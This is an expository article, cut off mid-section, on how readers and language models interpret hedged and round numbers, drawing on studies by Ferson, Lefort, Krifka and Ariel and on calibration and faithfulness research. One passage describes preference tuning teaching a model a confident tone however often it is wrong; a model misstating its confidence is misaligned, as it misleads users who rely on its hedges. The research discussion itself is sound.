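# How people and language models read and write approximate numbers and verbal hedges

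## Approximate numbers, hedges and what it means to read them correctly

A reporter covering a march can write that 2,300 people took part, that about 2,300 did, that the crowd was on the order of 2,000, or that it was probably 2,300. All four sentences may rest on the same count, but they give readers different ideas of how far the true figure could be from the printed one and how confident the reporter is in it. Words such as "about", "on the order of" and "probably" are called hedges. Psychologists, climate scientists and intelligence agencies have long worried about them, because a reader who takes a hedge more narrowly or more loosely than the writer meant can form a false belief from an honest sentence. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now read and write such sentences for a great many people. The same questions therefore apply to models, including what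 range or probability they attach to a hedge and whether the hedges they write match the information they have.

The four versions differ in width and probability. Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, separates statements that give one value and its probability ("2 mm of rain is likely") from statements that give a range ("0–4 mm of rain"). A fuller statement combines the two, such as "0–4 mm of rain is very likely". By that standard, every version of the march sentence is incomplete. A reader of "about 2,300" learns that there is a range, but not how wide it is or how likely it is to contain the true figure. "Probably 2,300" gives some idea of the probability, but the reader has to guess the width.

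### Approximators, probability words and "I think"

An approximator is a word or phrase that changes how precisely a reader should take a number. Some are symmetric and allow values on either side of the number ("about", "roughly", "around"), some are one-sided ("at least", "more than", "fewer than"), and some give a range ("between 2,000 and 2,500"). This division follows Ferson, O'Rawe and colleagues (2015), in *Natural language of uncertainty*. "Exactly" is also an approximator, but it tells the reader to take the number more precisely.

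An expression's implied range runs from the lowest to the highest value a reader takes it to allow. In *Explaining vague language*, Égré and Spector (2024) contrast "between 10 and 30", which fixes both ends, with "around 20", which means somewhere from 20 − *t* to 20 + *t* for an unstated *t* that the reader has to work out. One-sided phrases also suggest that a number is high or low. Teigen points out that "more than 100 people" suggests a crowd and "less than 200" a shortfall, though both can be true of the same 150 people.

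Probability words such as "likely", "possible" and "almost certain" apply to a whole claim, as do phrases such as "I think". In *Hedging in discourse*, the philosopher van Elswyk argues that a plain statement signals that the speaker knows it to be true, and that a statement hedged with "I think", "probably" or "might" does not. One piece of evidence is that "How do you know?" is a natural reply to "The monstera wilted" but an odd reply to "The monstera wilted, I think".

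However, the same words do not always hedge. If someone asks "Do you think the monstera wilted?", "I think it wilted" answers the question directly. "Theresa thinks the monstera wilted" weakens the claim without expressing the speaker's own doubts, as does "police think 2,300 people marched". A program that measures caution by counting hedge words will get both kinds of case wrong.

"Probably 2,300" is awkward because it applies a probability word to a quantity. *Scalar vs. Epistemic Vagueness* (Sauerland and Stateva 2007) separates words like "approximately", which need a point on a scale, from words like "maybe", which go with almost anything. A dish can be "maybe Beef Stroganoff" but hardly "approximately Beef Stroganoff". Yet the two kinds of word have similar effects on a quantity. In an example from *Divergent Approximators* (Zaroukian 2011), someone asks how many people competed and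 is told "maybe twenty". The listener then considers 18, 19, 21 and 22. If the question is which player has the most fouls, and "twenty" is a shirt number, the listener instead considers players 6, 77 and 15, whose numbers need not be close to twenty.

So readers will tend to take "probably 2,300" to mean "somewhere near 2,300", even though "probably" literally expresses how certain the writer is. The two are still not synonyms. If today is a woman's birthday, one can say she is "maybe thirty", but "approximately thirty" sounds wrong because it allows ages such as 28 and three months. All this rests on linguists' own sense of what sounds right, which is good evidence that the distinction exists but poor evidence of how wide the ranges are.

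### Bare, round and sharp numbers

A bare number is one with no approximator. It may be round, which means it ends in zeros or (more weakly) in a 5, or it may be sharp, like 2,347. Roundness comes in degrees. For example, 2,000 is rounder than 2,300.

Under the significant-digits convention used in science, the last significant digit of a bare number shows its precision. Ferson and colleagues give the example of 1.23, which stands for anything from 1.225 to 1.235. By the same rule, 2,300 means 2,250 to 2,350 if the zeros are only placeholders. But a lesson by the science-video publisher JoVE points out that 1300 can have two, three or four significant figures, and that exponential notation can show which. The convention therefore allows the march figure to mean 2,250 to 2,350, 2,295 to 2,305, or a count correct to the person, and newspapers don't use exponential notation to show which is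 meant.

A worse limitation is that the convention cannot express much uncertainty. No single number stands for "10 to 16". Measurement laboratories therefore state the uncertainty separately. NIST (2019), the US standards agency, has its laboratories round a result to the same decimal place as its uncertainty and print both, as in 4.3 mg ± 2.0 mg. A reader who applied the convention to the 4.3 alone would infer a range from 4.25 to 4.35, which is forty times too narrow.

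### Three reasons to be vague

Often the writer does not know the exact value, for example because nobody counted the people at a march or somebody counted them badly. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2019) call this epistemic uncertainty in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*. It concerns questions that have a true answer, such as how many tigers there are in India, and better information would narrow the range. They distinguish it from aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance, as with the next spin of a roulette wheel.

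But a writer may also round a value they know exactly. An organiser with a list of 2,312 names may say "about 2,300", or just "2,300", because nobody needs the 12. Linguists use the term "pragmatic halo" for the set of nearby values that a speaker may be taken to allow when using a number loosely. Its size depends on the occasion. "Twenty dollars" is accurate enough for a $19.50 lunch when friends are chatting, but not on an expense claim.

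A number may also be approximate because the quantity itself varies. If a march takes place every spring and draws 1,900 people one year and 2,600 the next, "the march draws about 2,300 people" summarizes attendance that changes from year to year. More research would measure that variation better but wouldn't reduce it.

Writers use "about" for all three, and the surrounding sentence seldom shows which one they mean. Teigen discusses a proposal that words like "chance" and "likely" tend to refer to randomness in the world, while "sure" and "confident" tend to refer to the speaker's knowledge. Approximators offer no comparable clue. Égré and Spector assume that a cooperative speaker who knew the exact figure would give it, so "around" would be a sign of ignorance. This assumption is sensible when the exact figure matters to the listener, but it fails for the organiser with the list.

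How to test a hedge depends on why the writer used it. If the writer didn't know the true value, a tester can look it up and check whether the range contained it. If the quantity varies, there is no single true value, so the tester has to ask how much of the variation the range covers. If the writer was only rounding, "about" carries no information about confidence. For example, a model that looks up 2,312 and reports "about 2,300" is not unsure of the number.

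### Reading and writing as separate tasks

Reading a hedge takes a person or a model from a phrase to a range. Writing one goes the other way, from a range to a phrase. Ferson and colleagues call the two decoding and encoding, and to show what a full set of rules might look like they made one up. Applied to the march, it gives these ranges:

| Expression | Range under the invented rules |
|---|---|
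| exactly 2,300 | 2,290 to 2,310 |
| 2,300 | 2,250 to 2,350 |
| about 2,300 | 2,100 to 2,500 |
| around 2,300 | 1,300 to 3,300 |
| order 2,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 |

The rules are consistent and work in both directions. They are also arbitrary, since few English speakers would guess that "around" is five times as wide as "about". Ferson and colleagues expected that any such system would at best become jargon. They set it aside and studied how people interpret the words.

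Where an organisation has published a definition of a hedge, the correct reading is the one that matches the definition. Definitions differ between organisations. In the scales that Teigen reproduces, "likely" covers 66 to 100% for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and 60 to 90% for NATO. For ordinary English, the only standard is how other readers interpret the words. Those readers differ from one another, and they bring their own priors, meaning what they already believed about the quantity. For example, someone who reads that "about 2,300" people stood in a square, and knows that the square holds 2,400, will rule out any number above 2,400. Reading "about 2,300" correctly therefore means arriving at a range that competent readers with the same background would also find reasonable.

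A model may read approximate numbers well but write them badly, or the reverse. Suppose a model reads "about 2,300" as 2,100 to 2,500, as its users do. It might still write "about 2,300" for an estimate that runs from 1,500 to 3,500, and its users would assume a range five times too narrow. Another model might word its own estimates sensibly but drop the hedge when it copies figures from a report into a spreadsheet, entering "about 2,300" as 2300.

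Tact also makes people's hedges harder to interpret. In Teigen's example, a doctor who thinks a tumour is probably malignant may say "possibly" to be kind, and a patient who takes the word at face value will be misled.

### Calibration, coverage and faithfulness

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of statements that are true. If a forecaster marks 100 statements "80% sure" and 80 of them are true, the forecaster is calibrated at that level. If only 60 are true, the forecaster is overconfident by 20 points. The standard summary, according to *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), is expected calibration error. To compute it, a tester groups the statements by stated confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its size. If the overconfident forecaster also marks another 100 statements "60% sure" and 60 of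 those are true, the error across all 200 is half of 0.20 plus half of zero, or 0.10.

Coverage is the counterpart for ranges, which is the share of stated ranges that contain the true value. If seven out of ten ranges contain it, coverage is 70%, which is too low if the writer offered them as 90% ranges. A writer can raise coverage simply by giving wider ranges. "Between zero and ten million people" will contain the size of nearly any march, so a fair test must also take width into account.

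Faithfulness is how closely the confidence a model expresses in words matches its internal confidence, whether or not its claim is true. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) scores it as 1 − |*D* − *C*|, where *D* is how decisive the wording sounds on a scale from 0 to 1 and *C* is the internal confidence on the same scale. Suppose a model writes that a crowd was "almost certainly" above 2,000. If that wording rates 0.9 and the model's internal confidence is 0.6, the score is 1 − |0.9 − 0.6| = 0.7, whether the crowd turns out to be 2,300 or 900.

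A model can be faithful without being calibrated, or the reverse. If its internal confidence is 95% and it states 95%, but its answers are usually wrong, it is faithful and badly calibrated. A model that attaches "60% sure" to every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated. But if its internal confidence is 90% on half the questions and 30% on the other half, every stated figure is 30 percentage points away from its internal confidence, and the user can't tell which answers to double-check.

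The value of *D* in the formula depends on whose reading of the words counts. Gani and colleagues have a second language model rate the wording, guided by examples of how decisive people find various phrases. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, consider a weaker standard, under which a model need only use each phrase consistently, even if people use it differently. If a model always used "perhaps" when its confidence was high, for example, the word would be informative to anyone who had learned this. To test for such consistency, they average the model's internal confidence over all the sentences in which it uses a given phrase, then check whether the average holds steady from one kind of task to another. Steady averages would help a researcher who had a table of them, but an ordinary user would still give "perhaps"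 its usual meaning.

### Where a model's hedges come from, and how to find its confidence

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of human writing. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) notes that people mostly express uncertainty in such writing with hedges and seldom with figures. The model learns where writers tend to put "about" and "probably", but those writers chose the words to fit their own knowledge, not the model's. Developers then tune the model on human preferences: people compare answers, and training shifts the model towards the kind they favour. If they favour a confident tone, the model will learn to use one however often it is wrong. Companies may also write down the behaviour they want. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's Model Spec as a formal framework for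 model behaviour, and the Spec itself (OpenAI, 2025) lists expressing uncertainty among the ways to reduce the impact of a model's errors. None of this by itself ties a particular hedge to a particular level of confidence.

To check the link between a model's hedges and its confidence, researchers need a number for the confidence. There are two common ways to get one from outside the model, and the simpler is to ask the model for it. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026), for instance, prompts the model to state a number alongside its final answer, then divides that number by 100 to put it on a scale from 0 to 1. The weakness of this method is that the model generates the number as text, in the same way as the hedge the number is meant to check.

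The alternative is to ask the model the same question many times and measure how often its answers agree. This works because a model normally picks each word partly at random, so an answer it only weakly favours will not come up every time. In an example from *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025), the most frequent answer appears in 6 of 10 samples, so the confidence is 0.6. Free-form answers are harder to compare because two can agree in different words, so Liu and Cohan take each sentence of an answer and compute the share of the resampled answers that do not contradict it. Long chains of reasoning are harder still, because a second run may take entirely different steps. Gani and colleagues therefore hold the earlier steps fixed, let the model continue from that point ten times, and count how many continuations are consistent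 with the original step. For estimated quantities, someone has to decide whether 2,300 and 2,340 count as the same answer, and a strict rule will make a model look far less confident than a loose one.

Agreement also doesn't prove that an answer is true, as *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) points out in reviewing these methods. A model that has absorbed a wrong attendance figure for a march from many web pages may repeat it ten times out of ten. This isn't a problem for faithfulness, because the model really is confident, but calibration still has to be checked against the actual number of marchers.

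## What ranges people attach to "about", "roughly" and "on the order of"

A tester has to know what people take "about 2,300" to mean before judging whether a language model reads it correctly. The largest study of this is a 2015 experiment by Ferson and colleagues. The people they asked gave "around" and "about" nearly the same range, although the researchers' own invented rules had made "around" five times as wide.

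### Sentences that differ in one word

The researchers hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. They took sentences from a trivia site, such as "Greece enjoys more than 250 days of sunshine a year". They replaced the original approximator with another chosen at random, and swapped the number for one of similar size but different roundness, so that 246 might become 200, 245 or 290. This gave them 866 sentences about people, money, lengths, weights, times, speeds and percentages. They cut nonsense such as "500 days a year" but kept phrases that hardly anyone would say, such as "roughly 10,023".

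Workers saw the sentences in pairs that differed only in the approximator, such as "Roughly 25% of Canadians are Protestant" and "No more than 25% of Canadians are Protestant". For each sentence, they typed the lowest and highest possible values. If anything, this design should exaggerate the differences between approximators, because seeing two otherwise identical sentences side by side encourages people to answer differently.

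The test covered fifteen approximators plus the bare number, which the researchers counted as a sixteenth. They asked for 6,752 ranges and got 6,038 usable ones, with most of the rest unanswered. They also dropped 95 answers whose upper end was more than nine times the printed number or whose lower end was less than a ninth of it, because these were probably typing errors, such as 11,000 for 1,100.

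### Sixteen expressions, far fewer meanings

Nearly every worker gave a single value for "exactly", "precisely" and the bare number. (The next section covers the dispute over whether people read bare round numbers this strictly.) Workers gave much wider ranges for "about", "around", "approximately" and "roughly", and the four sets of answers were almost identical.

Among the one-sided words, readers treated "at least" and "no less than" as close to interchangeable and nearly always included the number itself. For "above" and "over", the lower end of the range was higher than the printed number in 42% of answers, so some people read "above 6.3" as excluding 6.3 and others read it as including 6.3.

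"Nearly" was the most ambiguous. Some workers put the range on both sides of the number and others put it only below, so only some readers could take "nearly 2,300" to mean 2,310. Ferson and colleagues advise interviewers to ask speakers which sense of "nearly" they intend, and suggest that text-mining programs flag the word.

Jerrold Sadock argued in 1977 that context affects approximators such as "about" so strongly that nobody could write rules for decoding them. Wierzbicka (1986), in *Precision in vagueness*, replied that even the vaguest approximator has an exact meaning, and paraphrased each one separately, including "around", "about", "approximately" and "roughly". The Mechanical Turk workers gave similar ranges for these four symmetric words, which offers little support for the idea that they differ in width. The words could still differ in ways that weren't visible to the study,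 since workers typed only a minimum and a maximum. For example, a footnote in *On the Optimality of Vagueness* (2020) suggests that "approximately 20" may sound more natural than "around 20" when the speaker knows the exact figure and it isn't 20.

### Ranges narrower than the rounding rule

Ferson and colleagues found that many answers gave a hedged number a narrower range than the significant-digits convention gives the bare number. This was true of 48% of answers for "about", 44% for "approximately", 42% for "around" and 40% for "roughly". They had expected few such answers, because adding "about" to 2,300 should widen the range or at least leave it unchanged.

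A few workers gave the same value as both minimum and maximum. This happened about 2% of the time for "approximately", including for "approximately 70 countries" and "approximately $124,000". The researchers attribute these answers to particularly literal-minded workers. Haste could also explain them, and the researchers acknowledge that people paid by the task may hurry.

### A formula for the width

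The researchers then fitted a formula for each approximator that predicts how wide a range people will give. It uses two properties of the number. One is its size, *z*, which is the base-ten logarithm of the number. The other is its roundness, *r*, which for whole numbers is the count of zeros at the end: 0 for 2,346, 2 for 2,300 and 3 for 2,000. There are extra terms for numbers whose last nonzero digit is 5, which drop out otherwise. For "about", what remains is

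log₁₀(width) = −0.2085 + 0.4285*z* + 0.2807*r* + 0.0147*zr*

For "about 2,300", *z* is 3.362 and *r* is 2. The four terms are −0.2085, 1.4405, 0.5614 and 0.0988, which add up to 1.892. The predicted width of the range is ten to the power 1.892, or 78. If the range is centred on 2,300, it runs from 2,261 to 2,339.

| Expression | Predicted width | Width of the bare number under the significant-digits convention |
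|---|---|---|
| about 2,346 | 17 | 1 |
| about 2,300 | 78 | 100 |
| about 2,000 | 156 | 1,000 |

People treat rounder numbers as less precise, as the convention says they should, but the effect is much smaller. Each extra zero multiplies the width by ten under the convention, but only roughly doubles it under the formula for numbers of this size. As a result, people give "about 2,346" a far wider range than the convention implies for 2,346, and "about 2,000" a far narrower range than it implies for 2,000. The figures of 40 to 48% average over sharp and round numbers, and the shortfall should be concentrated among the round ones, which are the numbers people mostly use with "about".

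The same calculation at 2,300 gives a width of 77 for "roughly", 87 for "around" and 97 for "approximately". The widest of the four is only 27% wider than the narrowest. The invented rules had given "about 2,300" a width of 400, which was about five times too wide, and "around 2,300" a width of 2,000, which was more than twenty times too wide.

These predictions leave out the zero-width answers, because zero has no logarithm. The omission hardly matters for the four symmetric words, which had few or no such answers, but it makes the formulas for "exactly", "precisely" and bare numbers nearly useless. About 94% of the answers for bare numbers had zero width, so the formula for them describes only the two dozen or so workers who gave other answers.

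### Readers differ more than words do

The formula predicts a typical answer, but individual answers vary widely around it. For "about", the standard deviation is 0.58 on the logarithmic scale, which corresponds to multiplying or dividing the width by nearly 4. If the answers follow a bell curve on that scale, about two thirds of those for "about 2,300" have a width between 20 and 300. One reader might therefore take the phrase to mean 2,290 to 2,310 and another 2,150 to 2,450, without either being unusual. The 27% difference between "roughly" and "approximately" is very small compared with this variation.

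Some of this scatter comes from the sentences, which covered very different subjects. The same person may allow a wider range for the height of a mountain than for a share of the population. The researchers found little evidence of such effects. The type of unit made no significant difference for any of the sixteen expressions. Whether the unit was countable made a barely significant difference for two, "almost" and "approximately", which is about what chance would produce in sixteen tests. But they had 189 different units and too few answers to examine each one, so the subject may matter in ways their seven broad groups did not show.

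An earlier study also points to real differences between people. According to Ferson and colleagues, the linguist Joanna Channell was the first to try to measure approximators. She asked 26 people about "about", "around", "or so", "not less than" and "x or y". Nearly all described an unbroken range, and the range always included the number mentioned. Measured as a percentage of that number, the widest ranges were about three times as wide as the narrowest, though the sample is too small for the exact ratio to mean much.

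So "about 2,300" has no single correct range for grading a model's answer. A fair test would check whether the model's range falls near the middle or at the edge of the spread of human answers. It could also check whether the model's output reflects the fact that human answers vary.

### The same question in French

In *Dimensions for automatic interpretation of approximate numerical expressions*, Lefort, Zibetti and colleagues (2017) asked 146 French speakers a simpler question. Participants gave the minimum and maximum values they associated with each of 24 expressions of the form "about x". The expressions appeared without sentences or units, to isolate the effect of the number. After removing outliers and ten unreliable participants, the researchers had 3,177 ranges. People who used mathematics regularly gave much the same answers as people who didn't.

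Their average range for "about 2,000" ran from 1,774 to 2,267, a width of 492. That looks like a flat contradiction of the 156 predicted for English. However, the two figures are different kinds of summary. The English formula gives the middle of the answers, while the French figures are averages, which a few very wide answers can pull up a long way. If the English answers scatter as described above, their average width should be about two and a half times the typical one. The comparison then looks like this:

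| Expression | Typical width, English | Average width, English | Average width, French |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 20 | 4.5 | 11 | 8 |
| about 200 | 26 | 63 | 61 |
| about 2,000 | 156 | 385 | 492 |
| about 4,730 | 50 | 124 | 162 |

The English averages depend on the assumption about scatter, and the two teams removed outliers by different rules. The results still agree well for two studies in different languages, only one of which used full sentences. In both, the range grows more slowly than the number. For English, the typical width falls from 22% of the number at "about 20" to 8% at "about 2,000", and for French the average width falls from about 42% to 25%. A fixed percentage for "about" will therefore be too narrow for small numbers or too wide for large ones. In both studies, "about 4,730" also has a much narrower range than "about 2,000", though it is the larger number.

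Lefort and colleagues tested three properties of the number separately. To test size, they compared numbers with the same last nonzero digit in the same position, such as 40 and 440. To test granularity, or roundness, they compared pairs such as 40 and 400. To test the last nonzero digit, they compared 20, 30, 40, 50 and 80. All three properties affected the ranges, but the digit's effect was uneven, since 500, 600 and 800 did not differ significantly.

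These results count against several linguists' theory that "about" extends a number halfway to its neighbours at the same level of roundness, so that "about 400" means 350 to 450 and "about 430" means 425 to 435. The theory is right that roundness matters, but it gives "about 100" and "about 800" the same width, whereas the French averages were 27 and 125. It fitted worst of the three models that Lefort and colleagues compared. The best model combined size, granularity and last digit on a logarithmic scale. A model based on Ferson and colleagues' three properties, with a special term for 5 instead of the last digit, was a fairly close second.

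The two teams disagree about whether a final 5 has a special effect. Ferson and colleagues pooled the four symmetric words and found that a final 5 makes ranges slightly wider than another nonzero digit would. An effect that large would arise by chance less than 1 time in 5,000. Of the four words taken separately, only "around" showed a clear effect. Lefort and colleagues concluded that 5 is no more special than any other digit, partly because the ranges for "about 50" and "about 80" did not differ significantly. But 80 is larger than 50, so its range should have been wider if 5 were like any other digit. The average width was 18 for "about 50", 17 for "about 80" and 11 for "about 40", as one would expect if 5 counted as a rounder digit. The hundreds show no such pattern, and the range for 500 was barely wider than the range for 400. The effect is probably real but small, and easy to miss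 in a sample of this size.

The French study also found that people centred the range on the number, to within 10%, in 79% of answers. The share was 90% for "about 1,500" but only 51% for "about 4,730". The researchers attribute the difference to a preference for round numbers as endpoints. Someone thinking about 4,730 may choose 4,700 and 4,800, which are 30 below and 70 above it. Some of the apparent asymmetry may therefore come from how people choose numbers to type, not from what "about" means to them.

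### What a minimum and a maximum leave out

Asking for two endpoints assumes that people have endpoints in mind. Lefort and colleagues doubt that they do in daily life, and propose showing people random values and asking whether "about x" covers each one. *How much is “about”?*, a companion paper by Lefort, Lesot and colleagues, treats "about 100" as a fuzzy number, to which values can belong by degrees. In a fuzzy 7, for instance, values from 6.5 to 7.5 might belong fully, with the degree falling to zero at 6 and 8. This seems closer to how the words feel, but Ferson and colleagues report that people in their preliminary work gave nothing more detailed than a range, even when asked.

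The form of the question can also change the answer. In the Mechanical Turk data, people gave wider ranges for rounder numbers with every approximator, including one-sided ones such as "over". Hesse and Benz later studied "more than *n*" with numbers from 50 to 200, on subjects where people have few expectations, such as the number of signatures on a petition. According to *Heavy Tails and the Shape of Modified Numerals*, they asked for a single best guess and found that it did not move further from *n* as *n* became rounder. Both results can be true, because a reader of "more than 100" may allow for a very high figure and still guess one not far above 100. Someone comparing a model with people therefore has to ask both the same question.

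### Two readings of "on the order of"

"On the order of" has two different readings, so none of these figures can be carried over to it. In the scientific reading, "order" is short for order of magnitude, a power of ten. "On the order of 1,000" then means the true figure is closer to 1,000 than to 100 or 10,000. If closeness is measured by ratio, that allows anything from about 316 to about 3,162. In the loose reading, the phrase is simply a more technical-sounding "about", and "on the order of 2,000" might mean 1,900 to 2,100.

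Ferson and colleagues give both readings. They list "on the order of" with "about" and "roughly" as a symmetric approximator, but their illustrative rules give "order *x*" an asymmetric range, from half of *x* to five times *x*. The rule makes most sense for powers of ten. It gives 500 to 5,000 for 1,000 and 5,000 to 50,000 for 10,000, so the ranges meet without overlapping and every figure belongs to one power. The rule is harder to defend for 2,000, where it gives 1,000 to 10,000, because a crowd of 9,000 would then be both "on the order of 2,000" and "on the order of 10,000".

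The number is a clue to which reading the writer intends. A writer who wants to convey only the power of ten could write "on the order of 1,000" instead of "on the order of 2,000". Someone who writes "on the order of 2,300" has kept two digits, presumably to give the reader more information. So the loose reading is more plausible after 2,300, and the power-of-ten reading is more plausible after 1,000. However, this argument assumes a sensible writer, and people also pick the phrase because it sounds scientific.

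How ordinary readers interpret "on the order of" is unknown. The phrase was not among the sixteen expressions tested on Mechanical Turk, Channell's study did not cover it, the French study used only "about", and no later experiment seems to have filled the gap. At 2,000, the illustrative rule gives a range 9,000 wide, nearly sixty times the typical width of 156 for "about", so an engineer who meant the wider range would be badly misunderstood by a manager who assumed the narrower one. Researchers could use the existing method to ask people for the lowest and highest possible values of "on the order of 1,000", "on the order of 2,000" and "on the order of 2,300", and see whether the ranges shrink as the numbers become less round.

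### Fixing the meanings or measuring them

Readers disagree about these ranges, but a rule can fix them in a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay a seller who presents documents that match agreed terms. Many such letters adopt the International Chamber of Commerce's *Uniform Customs and Practice for Documentary Credits* (2007). Under these rules, "about" or "approximately" before an amount, quantity or unit price allows up to 10% more or less, so "about 2,000 tonnes" covers a shipment of 1,800 to 2,200 tonnes. "On or about" a date means from five days before it to five days after.

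The bank has to accept or refuse from the documents alone, so a word that means something different to each reader would not help. Even an arbitrary rule is better than none here, because it applies only to letters of credit issued under it, and the people who use them can look it up. The 10% is also not far from the average French readers allowed for "about 2,000", though for "about 20" they allowed roughly twice as much.

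Ferson and colleagues say another advantage of a designed system is that it can guarantee an expression for every range, which ordinary English does not. They name two official definitions that caught on, Ronald Fisher's suggestion to call a result "statistically significant" when its probability is 5% or less, and the World Conservation Union's use of "critically endangered" for a species with at least a 50% chance of extinction within ten years. But they describe most such schemes as failures even within a single discipline, and they couldn't agree on one themselves.

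Such rules aren't easy to apply either. The researchers show how their rules combine by working out "at most about 300" as 0 to 350. But by their own definition "about 300" runs from 100 to 500, so the answer should have been 0 to 500. *The Creation of Puffin, the Automatic Uncertainty Compiler* (2021), which describes a tool for adding uncertainty to calculations, repeats the rules in a table. A note under the table defines a key quantity as the number of significant figures, where the original used the decimal place of the last significant figure. Taken literally, the note makes "about 7" mean 6.8 to 7.2 instead of 5 to 9.

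The bigger problem comes when a program applies a fixed rule to people who don't know it. *Imprecise uncertainty management with uncertain numbers to facilitate trustworthy computations* (Chen and Ferson, 2025) presents PyUncertainNumber, a software library for calculating with uncertain quantities. In the library's manual, *Interpret linguisitc hedges* turns "about 7" into 5 to 9 and "around 7" into −3 to 17. The formulas from the Mechanical Turk experiment give typical widths of 1.4 and 1.5. If a patient reported a headache that had lasted "around 7 days", the software's range would include negative durations, down to minus three days. PyUncertainNumber's *Uncertainty characterisation* calls these ranges "proposed". Still, it is odd that software Ferson helped to write uses the invented rules ten years after his own experiment found no such gap between the two words.

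*Less is More* (2020) also uses a fixed rule, in a system that answers questions from a database. The system treats "approximately" as plus or minus 1 for numbers up to 5 and plus or minus 5 for anything larger, so "approximately 14" means 9 to 19. The paper acknowledges that the rule works only in some cases and that a correct answer may involve numbers outside the range. For large numbers the range would be far too narrow, because "approximately 2,000" would mean 1,995 to 2,005.

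For ordinary prose, then, measured use is the better guide, since it reflects how readers understand the words. But Ferson and colleagues were disappointed by how little the words differ, because near-synonyms give a writer hardly any control over the width of the range. If an estimate runs from 1,500 to 3,500, none of the four symmetric words will convey that to a typical reader. Even a writer who knew the typical reading exactly would misjudge many individual readers by a factor of four.

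The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* advises its staff to avoid "about", "approximately" and "up to" with numbers because people interpret them differently. It notes that a speaker may find "66–90% certain" unnatural and say "about 80% certain" instead, but warns that at least some of the audience will then misunderstand.

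## Whether a round number without a hedge is read as approximate

When a reporter writes that 2,300 people marched, with no "about", a reader can take the figure as a count or as a rounded estimate. Linguists disagree about which reading is normal. Manfred Krifka and Peter Lasersohn hold that readers tend to take round numbers, but not sharp ones, as approximate. Mira Ariel and several colleagues hold that people read every number as exact unless it comes with a word such as "about". This matters to writers who round a shaky estimate and assume that readers will notice. Ferson and colleagues found that 94% of answers for bare numbers had zero width, which favours Ariel's view, but that figure combines round and sharp numbers.

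### Why a round number might sound loose

A road sign near Zurich airport gives the distance to a stop sign as 103 metres. In *Approximate Interpretations of Number Words*, Krifka asks why this strikes visitors as absurdly precise when "100 metres" would pass unnoticed. The explanation is that people can report a quantity in ones, tens or hundreds, and a coarser scale has fewer points, so each point covers a wider range of values. On a scale of tens, 40 stands for everything from about 35 to 45. The number 43 isn't on that scale, so anyone who says "forty-three" must be counting in ones. Someone who says "forty" could be using either scale, so the number may be exact or approximate.

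To show why a listener should read a round number as approximate, Krifka imagines a speaker reporting a whole number from 1 to 100, all equally likely. If the speaker says "thirty-eight", the listener can conclude that it is exact, because a speaker who meant it approximately could have said "forty", which is shorter and conveys much the same thing. "Forty" has no shorter alternative, so it could be exact or approximate. The exact reading has a probability of 0.01, while an approximate reading that covers 36 to 44 has a probability of 0.08 by Krifka's calculation (nine whole numbers would make it 0.09). The listener therefore chooses the approximate reading because it is more likely to be true.

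Shortness can't be the only thing that makes a number sound approximate, because "forty-five minutes" sounds looser than "forty minutes" even though the phrase is longer. Forty-five is on the scale of quarter-hours, where it covers 38 to 52 minutes, while forty is only on the finer scale of five-minute steps. Similarly, "24 hours" is looser than "23 hours".

The argument about "forty" has a gap, because a reading can be more likely to be true without being what the speaker meant. A Bayesian version closes the gap by including how often each kind of speaker would say the word. Suppose half of all speakers give exact counts and half round to the nearest ten. Exact speakers say "forty" for one count in a hundred, and rounding speakers say it for ten. A listener who hears "forty" should therefore raise the probability that it is an approximation from 50% to 10 in 11, or 91%. Even if only one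 speaker in five rounds, the probability rises from 20% to 71%. This shows what a rational listener would infer, but not whether real listeners reason this way.

Lasersohn introduced the idea of the pragmatic halo, the range of values close enough to the stated one for the purpose at hand. On this account, "three o'clock" still means exactly three o'clock, and 3:02 is only close enough. Adding "exactly" shrinks the halo. Cummins (2019) makes a stronger claim in *Some contexts requiring precise number meanings*. People can judge "100 people attended" to be true when 98 or 102 did, and Cummins argues that this is possible only if "100 people" has itself taken on an approximate meaning.

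### Why a round number might sound exact

Ariel begins by comparing numbers with other words. Between "nice" and its neighbours, such as "attractive" and "kind", are meanings that have no word of their own, so a speaker can stretch "nice" to cover some of them. Nobody can have a number of marbles between 30 and 31, so stretching "30" would mean covering 31, which already has its own name. A scale of tens would leave room to stretch, but Katzir and Ariel (2026) explain in *Don't overthink! Round number expressions are interpreted sharp* that Ariel expects people to keep counting by ones, for round and sharp numbers alike.

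Ariel also uses evidence from how people talk, assuming that speakers mark unusual meanings and leave usual ones unmarked. In recordings of spoken American English, speakers explicitly loosened a set of five numbers about 25% of the time, but words such as "nice" and "blue" only about 3% of the time. In the British National Corpus, a large collection of British texts and speech, "about fifty" is 97 times as common as "exactly fifty". If "fifty" were already loose, we would expect people to need "exactly" more often. But people may seldom have an exact count to report, in which case "about" would be common whatever "fifty" meant on its own.

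Reading times offer a more direct test. If people read round numbers as approximate by default, a context that calls for an exact figure should slow them down. Aparicio (2017) looked for this delay in several experiments and didn't find it. Where reading times differed, people processed the exact interpretations faster.

### Four experiments on marbles and history books

In May 2026 Katzir and Ariel published four experiments that directly tested the two positions. Native speakers of American English, recruited through the website Prolific, read statements such as "There are 30 marbles in the red bowl". The round numbers ran from 20 to 90, and the sharp ones were two higher, such as 32. Each person saw only one kind of number in the test sentences, so that the contrast wouldn't prompt them to think about rounding.

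People evidently know that speakers round, since they gave round numbers more leeway in one experiment. The 420 participants read a statement containing a number and then the true count, which either matched the number or differed from it by 3, 7 or 14. They decided whether the speaker had given "a reasonable description". When the number was off by 3, the odds of acceptance were about 12 times as high for a round number as for a non-round one, although the data are compatible with anything from 3 to 43 times. When it was off by 7, the odds were about 6 times as high, and when it was off by 14, there was no clear difference.

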